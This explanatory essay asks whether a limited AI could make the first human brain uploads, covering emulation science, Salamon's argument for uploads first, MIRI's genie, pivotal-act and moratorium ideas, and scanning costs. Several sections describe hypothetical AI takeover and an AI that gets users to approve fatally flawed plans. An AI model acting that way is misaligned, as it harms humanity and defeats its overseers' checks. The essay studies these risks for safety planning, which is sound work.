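# Whether a limited, trusted AI could safely carry out the first uploads of human minds

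## What whole-brain emulation is, and why some want it before superintelligent AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into a computer, in enough detail that the running program thinks and acts as that brain would. A person running in this form is called an upload. Nobody has yet uploaded a human or produced a convincing emulation of any animal. Some people who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning machines far more capable than humans at almost every kind of thinking, still favor the idea. They hope that uploads, as digital minds with human motives, could arrive first and do the work of making such machines safe.

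*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may catch the writer's style and opinions, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood episode the diary leaves out. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The difference matters to anyone planning to trust the result, because a simulation may match a person on every familiar question but behave differently from them in a situation nobody tested.

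Researchers haven't settled how fine the "chosen level" has to be. Some would accept neurons and their connections, while others want individual molecules. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the field hasn't agreed on what "good enough" means.

### The scan and the functional model

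An emulation needs a scan and a functional model, and neither is any use without the other.

Scanning records the structure and chemistry of a particular brain. At present it destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

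The functional model is the set of rules for how neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) respond to signals and change. It has to cover plasticity, the lasting changes that underlie learning and memory. An emulation without plasticity might hold a short conversation but could not remember it the next day.

Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that a connectome isn't enough to run a model of a brain. A connectome is essentially a large table that counts the synapses running from each neuron to every other. A working model also requires values for how strongly each synapse acts, how long a signal takes to cross it and how excitable each neuron is. The table contains none of these, so modellers take some from the literature, fit others to data and guess the rest.

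It is also uncertain whether even a perfect scan of a dead brain would capture everything that makes a person. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. Yet the median respondent gave only about a 40 percent chance that an emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain. A closely related question asked whether such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 75 percent and around 10 percent, so the median there falls between two groups of respondents. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited took part, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

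### Why a general AI with the wrong aims is feared

A general AI could do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research on AI. This could lead to self-improvement, in which an AI raises its own abilities or builds a more able successor, and each gain helps with the next. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that if people develop a general AI, it will be because a group of human researchers was clever enough to design a machine about as good at research as they are. If that machine then worked on its own design, she argued, it could quickly surpass human ability.

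She gave other reasons to expect speed. Designing the first digital mind is hard, but copying it is as easy as copying any software, so if enough computers exist by then, there could soon be billions of copies. Faster hardware would make each copy think faster. Copies of a single mind should also work together more easily than strangers do.

None of this would be alarming if the machine had the same goals as people. But the more intelligent an agent is, the more deeply it can rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill everyone, even if the agent were merely indifferent to people. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and designed minds could have a still wider range of values, so Salamon compared building a powerful AI that would leave human arrangements intact to threading a needle.

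### The case for uploads as a platform

An upload seems to avoid the problem of giving an AI the right values, because it copies the values of the person uploaded. Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. She did not claim that this made them harmless, and her slide at that point showed soldiers marching.

She and Shulman also did not think that a world of uploads would last. If human researchers can design a general AI, then simulated humans on faster hardware can design one sooner, so emulation leads to AI unless someone permanently stops the research. Uploads would also change, because people could try variations on a brain, keep whichever worked and copy it across all the available hardware. An employer or a dictator could save a worker at a moment of peak productivity or obedience and restart from that point whenever the worker's mood changed. A clan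 of copies of one person might seize power, and competition might gradually eliminate human traits that give no competitive advantage.

But the present is not stable either. Salamon expected it to end in totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or not. She judged a period of uploads by whether it would improve the odds of a good outcome, and thought it probably would.

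Salamon's main reason for wanting uploads first is that they could give researchers more time to work on safety. Suppose that rivals are racing to build AI and the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader gets uploads first and can run them at a thousand times human speed, they could do four thousand years of thinking about safety in those four years. Uploads would also speed up along with the computers they run on, so the AI programs they were experimenting with would not seem to them to get faster, as they would to biological researchers. And since a team could boot the same person repeatedly from the same saved state, it could test how that person behaves in a given role far more thoroughly than any employer can today. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might rule out such testing.

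Much of this argument depends on the speed-up, and present hardware is nowhere near it. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Max Schons, project lead of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, describes the nearest thing so far to a human-scale model. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, and the model ran at 1/120 of biological speed. At that pace, a four-year lead gives about twelve days of thought. Better machines would surely improve on this, because the processors spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another, and Salamon's claim was conditional on plentiful hardware. Still, the four thousand years are possible only if computers are already far ahead of brain science when the first upload arrives.

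Others have doubted that an emulation's human origins would make it safe. Keith Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) summarises a workshop where Randal Koene, who chairs the Carboncopies Foundation, raised the possibility that a single uploaded bad actor could become all-powerful. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. Highly capable emulations that were no longer quite human could then set off the runaway that people fear from AI. Salamon had conceded much of this in 2011, saying that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". The argument from human values therefore applies only to uploads that stay close to the original person, and it depends on somebody keeping them that way.

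She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and she thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. More funding might ease that bottleneck, though all three also contribute to work on brain-like AI.

### Where emulation stands in late 2026

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Researchers have since built models that reproduce particular behaviours, but most of them would not say that any model recreates the whole worm. Davy Deng, another of the doctoral students whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Schons adds that the best recordings catch only about half of the neurons in an immobilised worm and under a third in a crawling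 one, because no current software can track such a small body as it twists. Modellers therefore lack much of the activity data they need to fit the rules.

Most of the recent progress has been on the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used it to build a simple simulation of the brain. Every simulated neuron follows the same rule: it adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition, multiplied by a single constant for the entire brain, which the group found by trial and error.

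When the group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that 91 percent of the 164 predictions the group could check against experiments were correct. That is a striking result for so crude a model, and it suggests that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does. But the predictions cover only feeding and the grooming of antennae. The group silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model does not fly or learn.

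Another fly model gives a stronger reason for optimism. Researchers kept the measured wiring of the visual system fixed and tuned the missing parameters until the network could detect motion. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, the network's predictions of real neurons' activity then agreed with about 25 independent studies whose data were not used in the tuning.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that it had uploaded a fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's own account, was more modest and called the fly a work in progress. Shiu, also a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, is now Eon's chief engineer. The company had joined the Berkeley model to an existing virtual body, so that the body's senses feed the brain model and the model's motor neurons drive the legs. Nobody has measured how a fly's motor neurons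 produce forces at its joints, so Eon's engineers had to construct that link themselves and were free to adjust it until the movement looked right. By mid-October the company had published no peer-reviewed paper on the work.

A lifelike walk proves little in any case. Within three weeks of Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a preprint about a virtual fly with the wiring of a worm (covered in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). The fly walked convincingly because the group had placed a small trained network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, which supplied what the worm's wiring did not.

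A better map came out in September, covering a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. It includes 166,700 neurons and lets modellers follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons. Hobbyists soon made demonstrations of it playing video games. Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked for the source code of these demonstrations and found that most of what he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring.

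Emulating larger brains is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and that the widest recordings cover roughly one million of some 70 million neurons. The largest human map is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Fudan model has about as many neurons as a human brain, but its makers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

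### Forecasts

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the report's short summary, expects emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and young fish, within the decade if someone pays for them, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The dates for mice and humans come from Schons's essay. He calls them optimistic and says they depend on success with a small brain first.

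| Brain | Schons: first convincing emulation | Cost | His error bars | Median date in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | – | – | – | about 2045 |
| Fruit fly or young fish | in three to eight years | about $100 million | – | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | ten times the cost, ten more years | about 2065 |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years | about 2125 |

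With error bars, Schons's estimate for a human emulation ranges from the late 2060s to the late 2090s. The surveyed neuroscientists are more pessimistic, and their median date for the worm is later than his for the mouse. Both put a human emulation decades away, but neither set of dates deserves much confidence, because Schons leads a project meant to draw people and money into the field, and many of the neuroscientists were answering about a field that is not their own.

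Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be a generic one, without any particular person's memories or character. The late 2040s date is for this generic emulation. Shulman and Salamon's plan calls for an upload of somebody whom others have reason to trust, which would be a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

AI has advanced without a map of the brain. Language models already converse fluently and write software, while the best emulation covers a few behaviours of a fly. Schons came to the subject hoping that brain emulation would make advanced AI safer, but he writes that the speed of AI development has left him less certain that it would. For uploads to come first, the world would have to hold general AI back for about two decades on the most hopeful estimate, and for most of a century on others.

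Near the end of her talk, Salamon briefly mentioned a way around this, in which a partly controlled AI could make the emulations and the emulations could then make the more sophisticated AI. If AI must come first, can a limited one, with deliberately restricted abilities or tasks, be used to make the uploads?

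## Proposals to have a limited AI make the first uploads

Writers differ on how much the AI would do. In the most cautious version, scientists run the uploading project and use AI as a tool, much as they use microscopes. In the boldest, AIs that already match humans do nearly all the thinking, while governments hold back anything more capable. Hardly any of these writers advocate the idea. One used it to illustrate how hard it is to give an AI a safe task, and the fullest recent discussion is by someone who doubts that uploads would help.

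There are four main versions, listed here roughly by how much they leave to the AI.

| Version | Who gives the orders | What the AI does | What it delivers | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | The researchers, step by step | Traces neurons, fits the functional model | Pieces that people assemble into an emulation | Stays in use as laboratory software |
| AI under orders | Its users, one task at a time | Plans and carries out the whole upload | A running upload | Waits for the next order |
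| Several narrow AIs | Their users, separately | One job each, such as designing computers | Computers, brain models or an uploading machine | People can retire it once its product works |
| Uploading during a pause | Left open | Nearly all the intellectual work | Uploads, perhaps a year later | Stays available, while stronger AI is banned |

### What "trusted" means

People who say that such an AI would be trusted may mean that it is too weak to do great harm, whatever it is inclined to do. They may instead mean that they have evidence that it does what its users intend, even when it could do something else. Software that traces neurons through images can be trusted because it is weak. A machine that can work out for itself how to upload a person is probably too capable to be trusted for that reason, so its users would need evidence that it does what they intend.

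The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued for seeking both kinds of trust. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a note by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, advises developers to aim for the bare minimum of capabilities, because each additional one makes the work harder and adds another way to fail. It also recommends a system that fails safely if it turns out much smarter than intended. A reader asked whether developers could run an AI with a known, unsolved flaw if they kept it too small for the flaw to show. The reply was that anyone who relies heavily on this with a first general AI is probably in serious trouble, and that a system that never looks for solutions its users don't want would be better than one that looks for them and fails for lack of hardware.

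### A human-led project with AI as a tool

The best-known plan of this kind comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad. He presented it in May 2023 to about thirty specialists near Oxford. According to the Foresight Institute's report of that meeting, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, they had returned to the subject because many people now expected general AI sooner, and some wondered whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward too. The report says such an effort would make sense only if general AI was not extremely close, if more effort could speed up emulation, and if it brought no new dangers.

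In davidad's plan, technicians slice a preserved brain and swell the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Fluorescent tags show where different receptor proteins are. Other researchers record activity in living brain slices and organoids (small clumps of human nerve tissue grown in a laboratory), then scan the same tissue. AI learns from these pairs how structure gives rise to activity. It can then fill in the values that a scan of a dead brain leaves out.

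*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan in which people stay in charge throughout and AI speeds up the work. In the discussion, with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, davidad ranked the jobs by how soon AI could speed them up. He put tracing neurons first, because AI had been doing that since 2017. He put planning how to manufacture the microscopes and maintaining them last, because he thought this would take something close to a superintelligence able to maintain a fleet of robots unaided. Sandberg expected AI assistants to help find errors in a simulation, but thought it would remain tricky to notice that the whole approach had left out something important about the brain.

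The result would be uploaded safety researchers. The discussion's organiser, jacobjacob, compared this with OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated safety researcher, and suggested that an upload might be easier to trust than a language model, much as Salamon had argued about AI in general. Without plasticity, though, the first uploads could resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

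The organiser also asked about the shortcut of training a very large network to predict neural activity, in the way that language models predict words. Thiergart feared that this would produce something powerful and not necessarily aligned with human aims. Davidad thought it slightly better than imitating words, but still likely to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. This version of the proposal does not cover such a network, because the network would itself be the product and people would have to trust it, whereas an AI that only helps to measure a brain can be discarded afterwards.

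Another speaker at the workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, expected more from AI. He suggested that the kind of network behind language models could learn the "structural language" of the brain, and thought a human upload might be possible within five years, with a scan costing under $100 million. Niccolò Zanichelli, later the lead author of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, doubted at the same meeting that either static maps or recordings through brain implants would allow a faithful reconstruction. More than three years later, nobody has mapped the connections of a whole mouse brain.

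Davidad comes closest to advocating this. He called his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding, and he could list what he would start if he had a billion dollars. But he has not made it his work, and he told the others that his work at ARIA, a British government research agency, was "a completely different plan".

### An AI ordered to upload somebody

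In 2016, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more independent machine in *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. This machine is a general AI that carries out a series of orders from people, each of which it can finish with limited effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a machine a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own authority.

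Arbital's *Faithful simulation* gives "upload this human and run them as a simulation" as an example of an order to an AI. The AI has to find a way to scan the brain, build the emulation and run it. It might use molecular nanotechnology (machines that work at the scale of molecules) for both the scan and the computers. Yudkowsky imagined that such an AI would describe its plan and the probable consequences, let people check them, and then act. Its users would look at the result and decide what to ask for next.

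He had several reasons for thinking a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask questions before and during the work. It needs only enough power for its task, and it has no reason to continue once the task is finished. Its users also have to explain only one job to it, which may be simpler than explaining everything that people value. This last reason suits uploading particularly well, because the users could leave the question of what a good future looks like to the person they had uploaded.

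Yudkowsky did not think any of this made the problem easy. Arbital describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that a genie's users will be tempted to abuse their power for as long as they have the genie, whereas a sovereign poses this danger mainly while people are still building it. In this version, then, the character of whoever gives the orders matters as much as the character of the upload.

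Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that having the AI take orders from actual people would make it only slightly safer and much less useful. A long project involves countless decisions, and a machine that had to consult someone about each of them would soon be useless. He preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and acts on the prediction, and he expected its mistakes about people to be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might find a fatal proposal that its user would mistakenly approve. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be far harder to build safely than a genie that avoids side effects.

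Uploading gives some support to both. No user could make every choice about how to model a synapse, so the AI would have to make most of them alone. But a user who saw only the finished plan could easily approve one with a fatal flaw.

### Uploading as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky was interested in this order because it might count as a pivotal act, a single achievement large enough to end the immediate danger from unsafe advanced AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more strictly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes too, and people often use the term loosely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, says that most of these people picked up the term from context after 2020 without reading the definition.

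Arbital requires the upload to run fast enough to make the exercise worthwhile, because one more person thinking at normal speed would not end any danger. People who discuss pivotal acts often describe a more specific version, in which the AI uploads several trustworthy people, who then think for a thousand subjective years (years as the uploads experience them) and, with luck, find a solution. At the thousandfold speed-up in Salamon's example, this would take one calendar year.

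Even then, the pivotal act would depend on what the uploads did with their conclusions. The thousand years would give them a better chance of finding the right answer, but somebody would still need the means to carry it out, whether that meant building a safe superintelligence or stopping everyone else from building one.

Arbital treats the order to upload a person as an open problem, one of several that show how much even a limited request would have to include. Yudkowsky was not recommending that anyone start such a project. He advised people to think about sovereigns first and list everything that could go wrong, because anyone who began with genies might stop considering difficulties too early.

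### Several limited AIs with separate jobs

An AI that could carry out that order alone would need to understand brains, computers and manufacturing. In online discussions of pivotal acts, people have suggested two ways to divide the work so that no single AI has to be so capable.

In one proposal, a limited AI designs a factory for extremely fast computers and a different AI does the neuroscience. The person who suggested this thought the neuroscience would be harder, and called the scenario rather silly because it assumes that one laboratory has an enormous lead over all the others.

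The other suggestion is to remove the AI before anyone uploads a human. A limited AI would build a nanotechnological system that learns to upload living tissue without damaging it. The system would practise on tissue from outside the brain, or at most on very small brains. People would then use it, without the AI, on increasingly complex animals and eventually on themselves.

Nobody seems to have worked out either proposal in detail. Dividing the work would limit what each AI knows, and people could test each product separately. But they would still have to combine the products and rely on a machine designed by AI. They might not understand a nanotechnological uploader well enough to be sure that it did only what it appeared to do.

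### What MIRI has said

MIRI's strategy statements have been more guarded about uploading than Yudkowsky's example might suggest. *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that MIRI's senior staff had come to expect general AI sooner than before. That December, MIRI (2017) described what it considered the most likely route to a good outcome. A well-run project with a lead over its rivals would build a "minimal aligned AGI", a general AI that does what its makers intend and has no more ability than the job requires. People would use it to automate a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology would end the period of acute danger. Humanity could then take its time over larger decisions.

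This broadly matches Yudkowsky's genie, but the statement does not name the tasks or mention uploading. According to the statement, general AI will probably arrive before any other technology that could end the danger, which would make it unlikely that uploads come first. A reader of Bensinger's note guessed that brain emulation was one of the technologies MIRI had in mind. Bensinger had explained that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had wavered over how to discuss them.

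The strategy update that MIRI (2024) published in January mentions uploading. By then MIRI thought that research on AI safety was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had turned to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not be trying to solve the problem of AI safety at all. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds, for example by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

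In 2017 MIRI wanted to use a minimal AI to buy time, but by 2024 it wanted governments to buy that time. Its leaders by then openly favoured pursuing uploading instead of building such an AI. MIRI's own objectives were policy, communications and research on AI, and did not include an uploading project. It is unclear whether MIRI still takes this view in late 2026.

### Uploading during a moratorium on stronger AI

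In a comment on the 2024 update, Will Aldred pointed out that the last AI models built before a pause in AI development might speed up uploading research considerably. The world would have to stop late enough for the models to automate much of the work, but before they might be dangerous. Aldred also wondered whether developers could push for models that were superhuman at neuroscience and little else.

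*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, examines what would happen if general AI came before whole brain emulation. It assumes that the AI could take over the tracing of neurons and the design of experiments almost completely. Laboratories would still have to grow and test neurons, then rehearse the whole procedure on mice before scanning a person. The memo estimates that the project would probably take more than a year. Its minimum estimate is about six months, which assumes that nearly everything works on the first attempt and that the project spends around $10 billion on equipment.

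The author considers this scenario without recommending it. In an open race, AI would keep improving while laboratories worked on the uploads, which would arrive too late to affect the outcome. They could matter only if a global moratorium held back stronger AI in the meantime. The author gives about a 1 percent chance that both the world would agree to a moratorium and copies of trusted people would provide some safety benefit that nothing cheaper could. This is one person's rough guess, in a memo written with an AI's help, but it is unusually explicit.

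The moratorium would also have to last until the first upload is finished. The memo assumes it has the same chance of collapsing every month. A moratorium that would last one year on average then has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a year's work on the upload, and about a 14 percent chance if the work takes two years.

The uploads would also be slower than the pivotal act requires. The memo estimates that with present connections between chips, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, a thousand subjective years would take two centuries, and adding more copies would not let any one of them finish sooner. Unless the AI also designed much better computers, the moratorium would have to hold for generations, or the uploads would have to find something useful long before their thousand years had passed.

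## The work the AI would have to do

A moratorium would have to outlast the uploading project, so it matters which parts of the project an AI could speed up. Software built for one kind of task already does some of the work. Other parts need a general researcher, human or artificial, who can make progress on a problem that nobody has yet defined. Some parts can't be hurried because they depend on chemistry or on growing cells.

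Davidad's full ranking in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, starting with the job that he expected AI to speed up first, was:

1. tracing neurons through images
2. modelling a nervous system's activity from a map of its wiring
3. steering microscopes so that they collect more data with fewer electrons or photons
4. engineering the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue
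5. planning the manufacture of the microscopes, and dealing with breakdowns and repairs

The list leaves out the job of noticing what is missing from the whole approach, which is the one that worried Sandberg. With that job added, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | Narrow software | General researcher | What intelligence cannot hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve and slice | Runs the robots | Designs the robots and the chemistry | Several weeks for gels to set and swell |
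| Image | Aims the microscopes | Designs, builds and repairs them | The scanning itself, once the microscopes exist |
| Trace the wiring | Nearly everything | Judges which errors matter | Almost nothing |
| Learn the functional model | Fits values to data | Chooses experiments, notices what is missing | One to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Test on animals | Runs and scores the tests | Works out why an emulation fails | Several weeks for each new animal |
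| Scan a person | The same as for an animal | Decides that the method is ready | The same chemistry, on a far larger brain |
| Run the emulation | Runs the program | Diagnoses odd behaviour | Waiting to see how it changes over time |

### Cutting up and imaging a brain

The 2026 memo on uploading during a moratorium estimates the work needed to swell a whole human brain in gel, as davidad proposed. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would need four or five days, mostly spent waiting, to set, swell, set again and absorb its stains. Handling the blocks would still take 1.8 to 3 million hours, a year's work for one or two thousand people. Robots could do much of the handling, and an AI could design better robots, but the chemistry alone would take several weeks no matter how many blocks were processed at once.

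Some tissue will probably be lost, and its location matters more than its amount. A commenter on davidad's plan pointed out that losing 1 percent of a brain's neurons could destroy the thalamus, without which the brain appears dead. A person can lose many more neurons without noticing if the damage is scattered.

Imaging is slow because a microscope covers only a tiny volume each second, and swelling the tissue increases the volume. Davidad worked through the numbers:

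- The human central nervous system occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it 11 times in each direction multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane of tissue at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic microns a second. A single microscope would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million years.
- Ten years is roughly 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time would take about 600,000 microscopes.
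- At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

This leaves out the cost of research and operation. Mass production might make the microscopes much cheaper. If their price fell by a fifth every time total output doubled, the last ones would cost about 1.4 percent as much as the first. At one microscope per square metre, they would fill a square floor nearly 800 metres on a side.

Faster microscopes would save even more, and estimates for other methods vary enormously.

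| Method | Machine-years for a human brain | Equipment cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gel and light-sheet microscopes (davidad) | 6 million | $120 billion | Number of microscopes |
| Best current gel method (2026 memo) | 900,000 | – | Slow optics |
| Electron microscopes (2026 memo) | 190,000 | about $100 billion | Show shapes but very little chemistry |
| Gel method with improved optics (2026 memo) | 16,000 | about $4 billion | Nobody has yet combined the two |
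| Gel and X-rays (davidad) | 3,000 | $3 billion | Few chemical labels |
| Gel and X-rays (Collins) | about 1 | – | Disputed resolution and speed |

The figure of 16,000 combines two technologies that exist separately. The first prepares tissue so that researchers can trace every neuron in a small sample. The second is a microscope that collects data 56 times faster than the one they used, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing.

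The X-rays would come from a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Logan Collins of Washington University told the Foresight Institute's workshop that one optimised synchrotron beamline could image a human brain in about a year. Davidad estimated that it would take 3,000 times longer, even assuming that research would make the beamlines ten times faster. He thought Collins's images would be too coarse to measure synapses accurately, which accounted for about a factor of ten of the difference. He also suspected that Collins was too optimistic about combining several improvements. Collins replied that he had since made estimates for a finer resolution.

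Davidad thought his original figure of about $100 billion came partly from McIntyre, whose own estimate at the workshop was less than a thousandth of that. The cost is unsettled when informed people disagree by so much. But engineers could resolve much of the disagreement without a general AI, by testing the rival methods on small samples. Participants in the discussion of davidad's plan suggested starting with six microscopes, then building 60, then 600.

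### Tracing the wiring

AI has come closer to taking over tracing than any other step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Most of the remaining labour goes into correcting the software's mistakes. Experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they checked in the cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped so far. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by September 2025 the newest software had cut the most important error rates by a factor of ten or more, and proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain cost about as much as imaging it. If the hours also fell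 tenfold, proofreading a human brain would still take 15 million people a year.

Another method might avoid most of the proofreading. Researchers can make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which software can use as a barcode to match two pieces of the same cell across a gap. So far they have shown only that the principle works.

Computing power is a smaller problem. The memo estimates that tracing a human brain with efficient software could cost as little as $500,000 in processor time. Storing the compressed images for a year at cloud prices would cost about $2.4 billion.

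It is less clear how accurate the tracing has to be. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if memories are stored in connections, missed synapses could erase or distort them, leaving the upload with a kind of amnesia. Better software will reduce the errors, but someone has to decide how many are acceptable, and that depends on how brains store information.

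### Learning how neurons behave

Davidad expected AI to help with the functional model almost as soon as with tracing, because he saw building the model as a mathematical problem. Given the brain's wiring and enough chemical detail, the software has to find equations that reproduce the brain's activity, though nobody knows how much chemical detail this requires.

A standard argument for leaving most of the chemistry out of the model starts from how quickly people react. Each neuron must respond faster still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse no further than across a synapse. The rest of the signalling must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across membranes. So a modeller needs to know only about membranes and synapses.

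Davidad accepted this, but he didn't think a map of their shapes would be enough. Membranes contain proteins that turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he guessed that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. He gave about a 70 percent chance that these proteins would be an obstacle, and about a 30 percent chance that glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, would be one.

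According to the memo, researchers can label only four to six kinds of protein at a time with fluorescent antibodies, and up to 20 over several rounds. Each round requires imaging the whole brain again. If 24 kinds mattered, imaging would take 64,000 to 96,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000. Davidad hoped that the size and shape of a synapse might show which proteins it contains. Researchers could then learn the relationship from samples and scan the rest of the brain with X-rays. But they would first have to label the proteins to find out whether the relationship exists.

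Other speakers at the workshop thought that even this would leave out too much. In the Foresight Institute's summary, Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University complained that his colleagues had overlooked glia, which nobody yet knows how to model. Barry Bentley, a bioengineer, said that in *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. He took this as evidence that neurons signal to one another in other ways too. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a third neuron could be driving both, but it does suggest that a wiring map misses something.

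Collecting the data to fit a model will also be hard. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameter values, because several sets of values may produce the same activity, so experimenters also have to switch neurons on and off to see what changes. The report recommends doing this in worms, flies and young fish, and using the results to predict activity from structure in larger brains. Adding every mechanism to the model just in case would not solve the problem, because, as Linssen and Koene note, the time it takes to fit a model rises drastically with the number of interacting variables.

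According to Sandberg, when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, the researcher looks for mistakes in the simulator, then in the scan, then in the experiment. The researcher considers that the model might be missing a whole kind of signal only if all three seem sound. AI assistants could run all these checks at once, but the last step takes a deep understanding of the field. In 2023, Sandberg thought that AI short of general intelligence had not shown that it could help with this. He worried that a project might keep adjusting its parameters until a bad model fitted the data.

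However, people could do the noticing instead of the AI. Another participant pointed out that if researchers face this question a few times a week, automating everything else might let them face it a few times a day. A project led by people could then go much faster with only narrow software, for as long as its staff kept having good ideas.

Researchers could also practise on easier cases. Sandberg suggested a "neural pretty printer", a program that takes an artificial network with a known function, turns it into realistic simulated biological tissue and produces fake scans of it. Researchers would then test whether their methods could recover the function. The paired recordings and scans of organoids in davidad's plan would provide another test. Both exercises would catch many mistakes, but the simulated tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers thought of, and an organoid has no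 memories or behaviour to reproduce.

### Why plasticity is the main unknown

Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and scientists have spent decades testing the equations that describe this. Synapses become stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes to synapses occur over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks the brain forms new connections and removes old ones. The slower changes involve more molecular machinery, and researchers know less about them.

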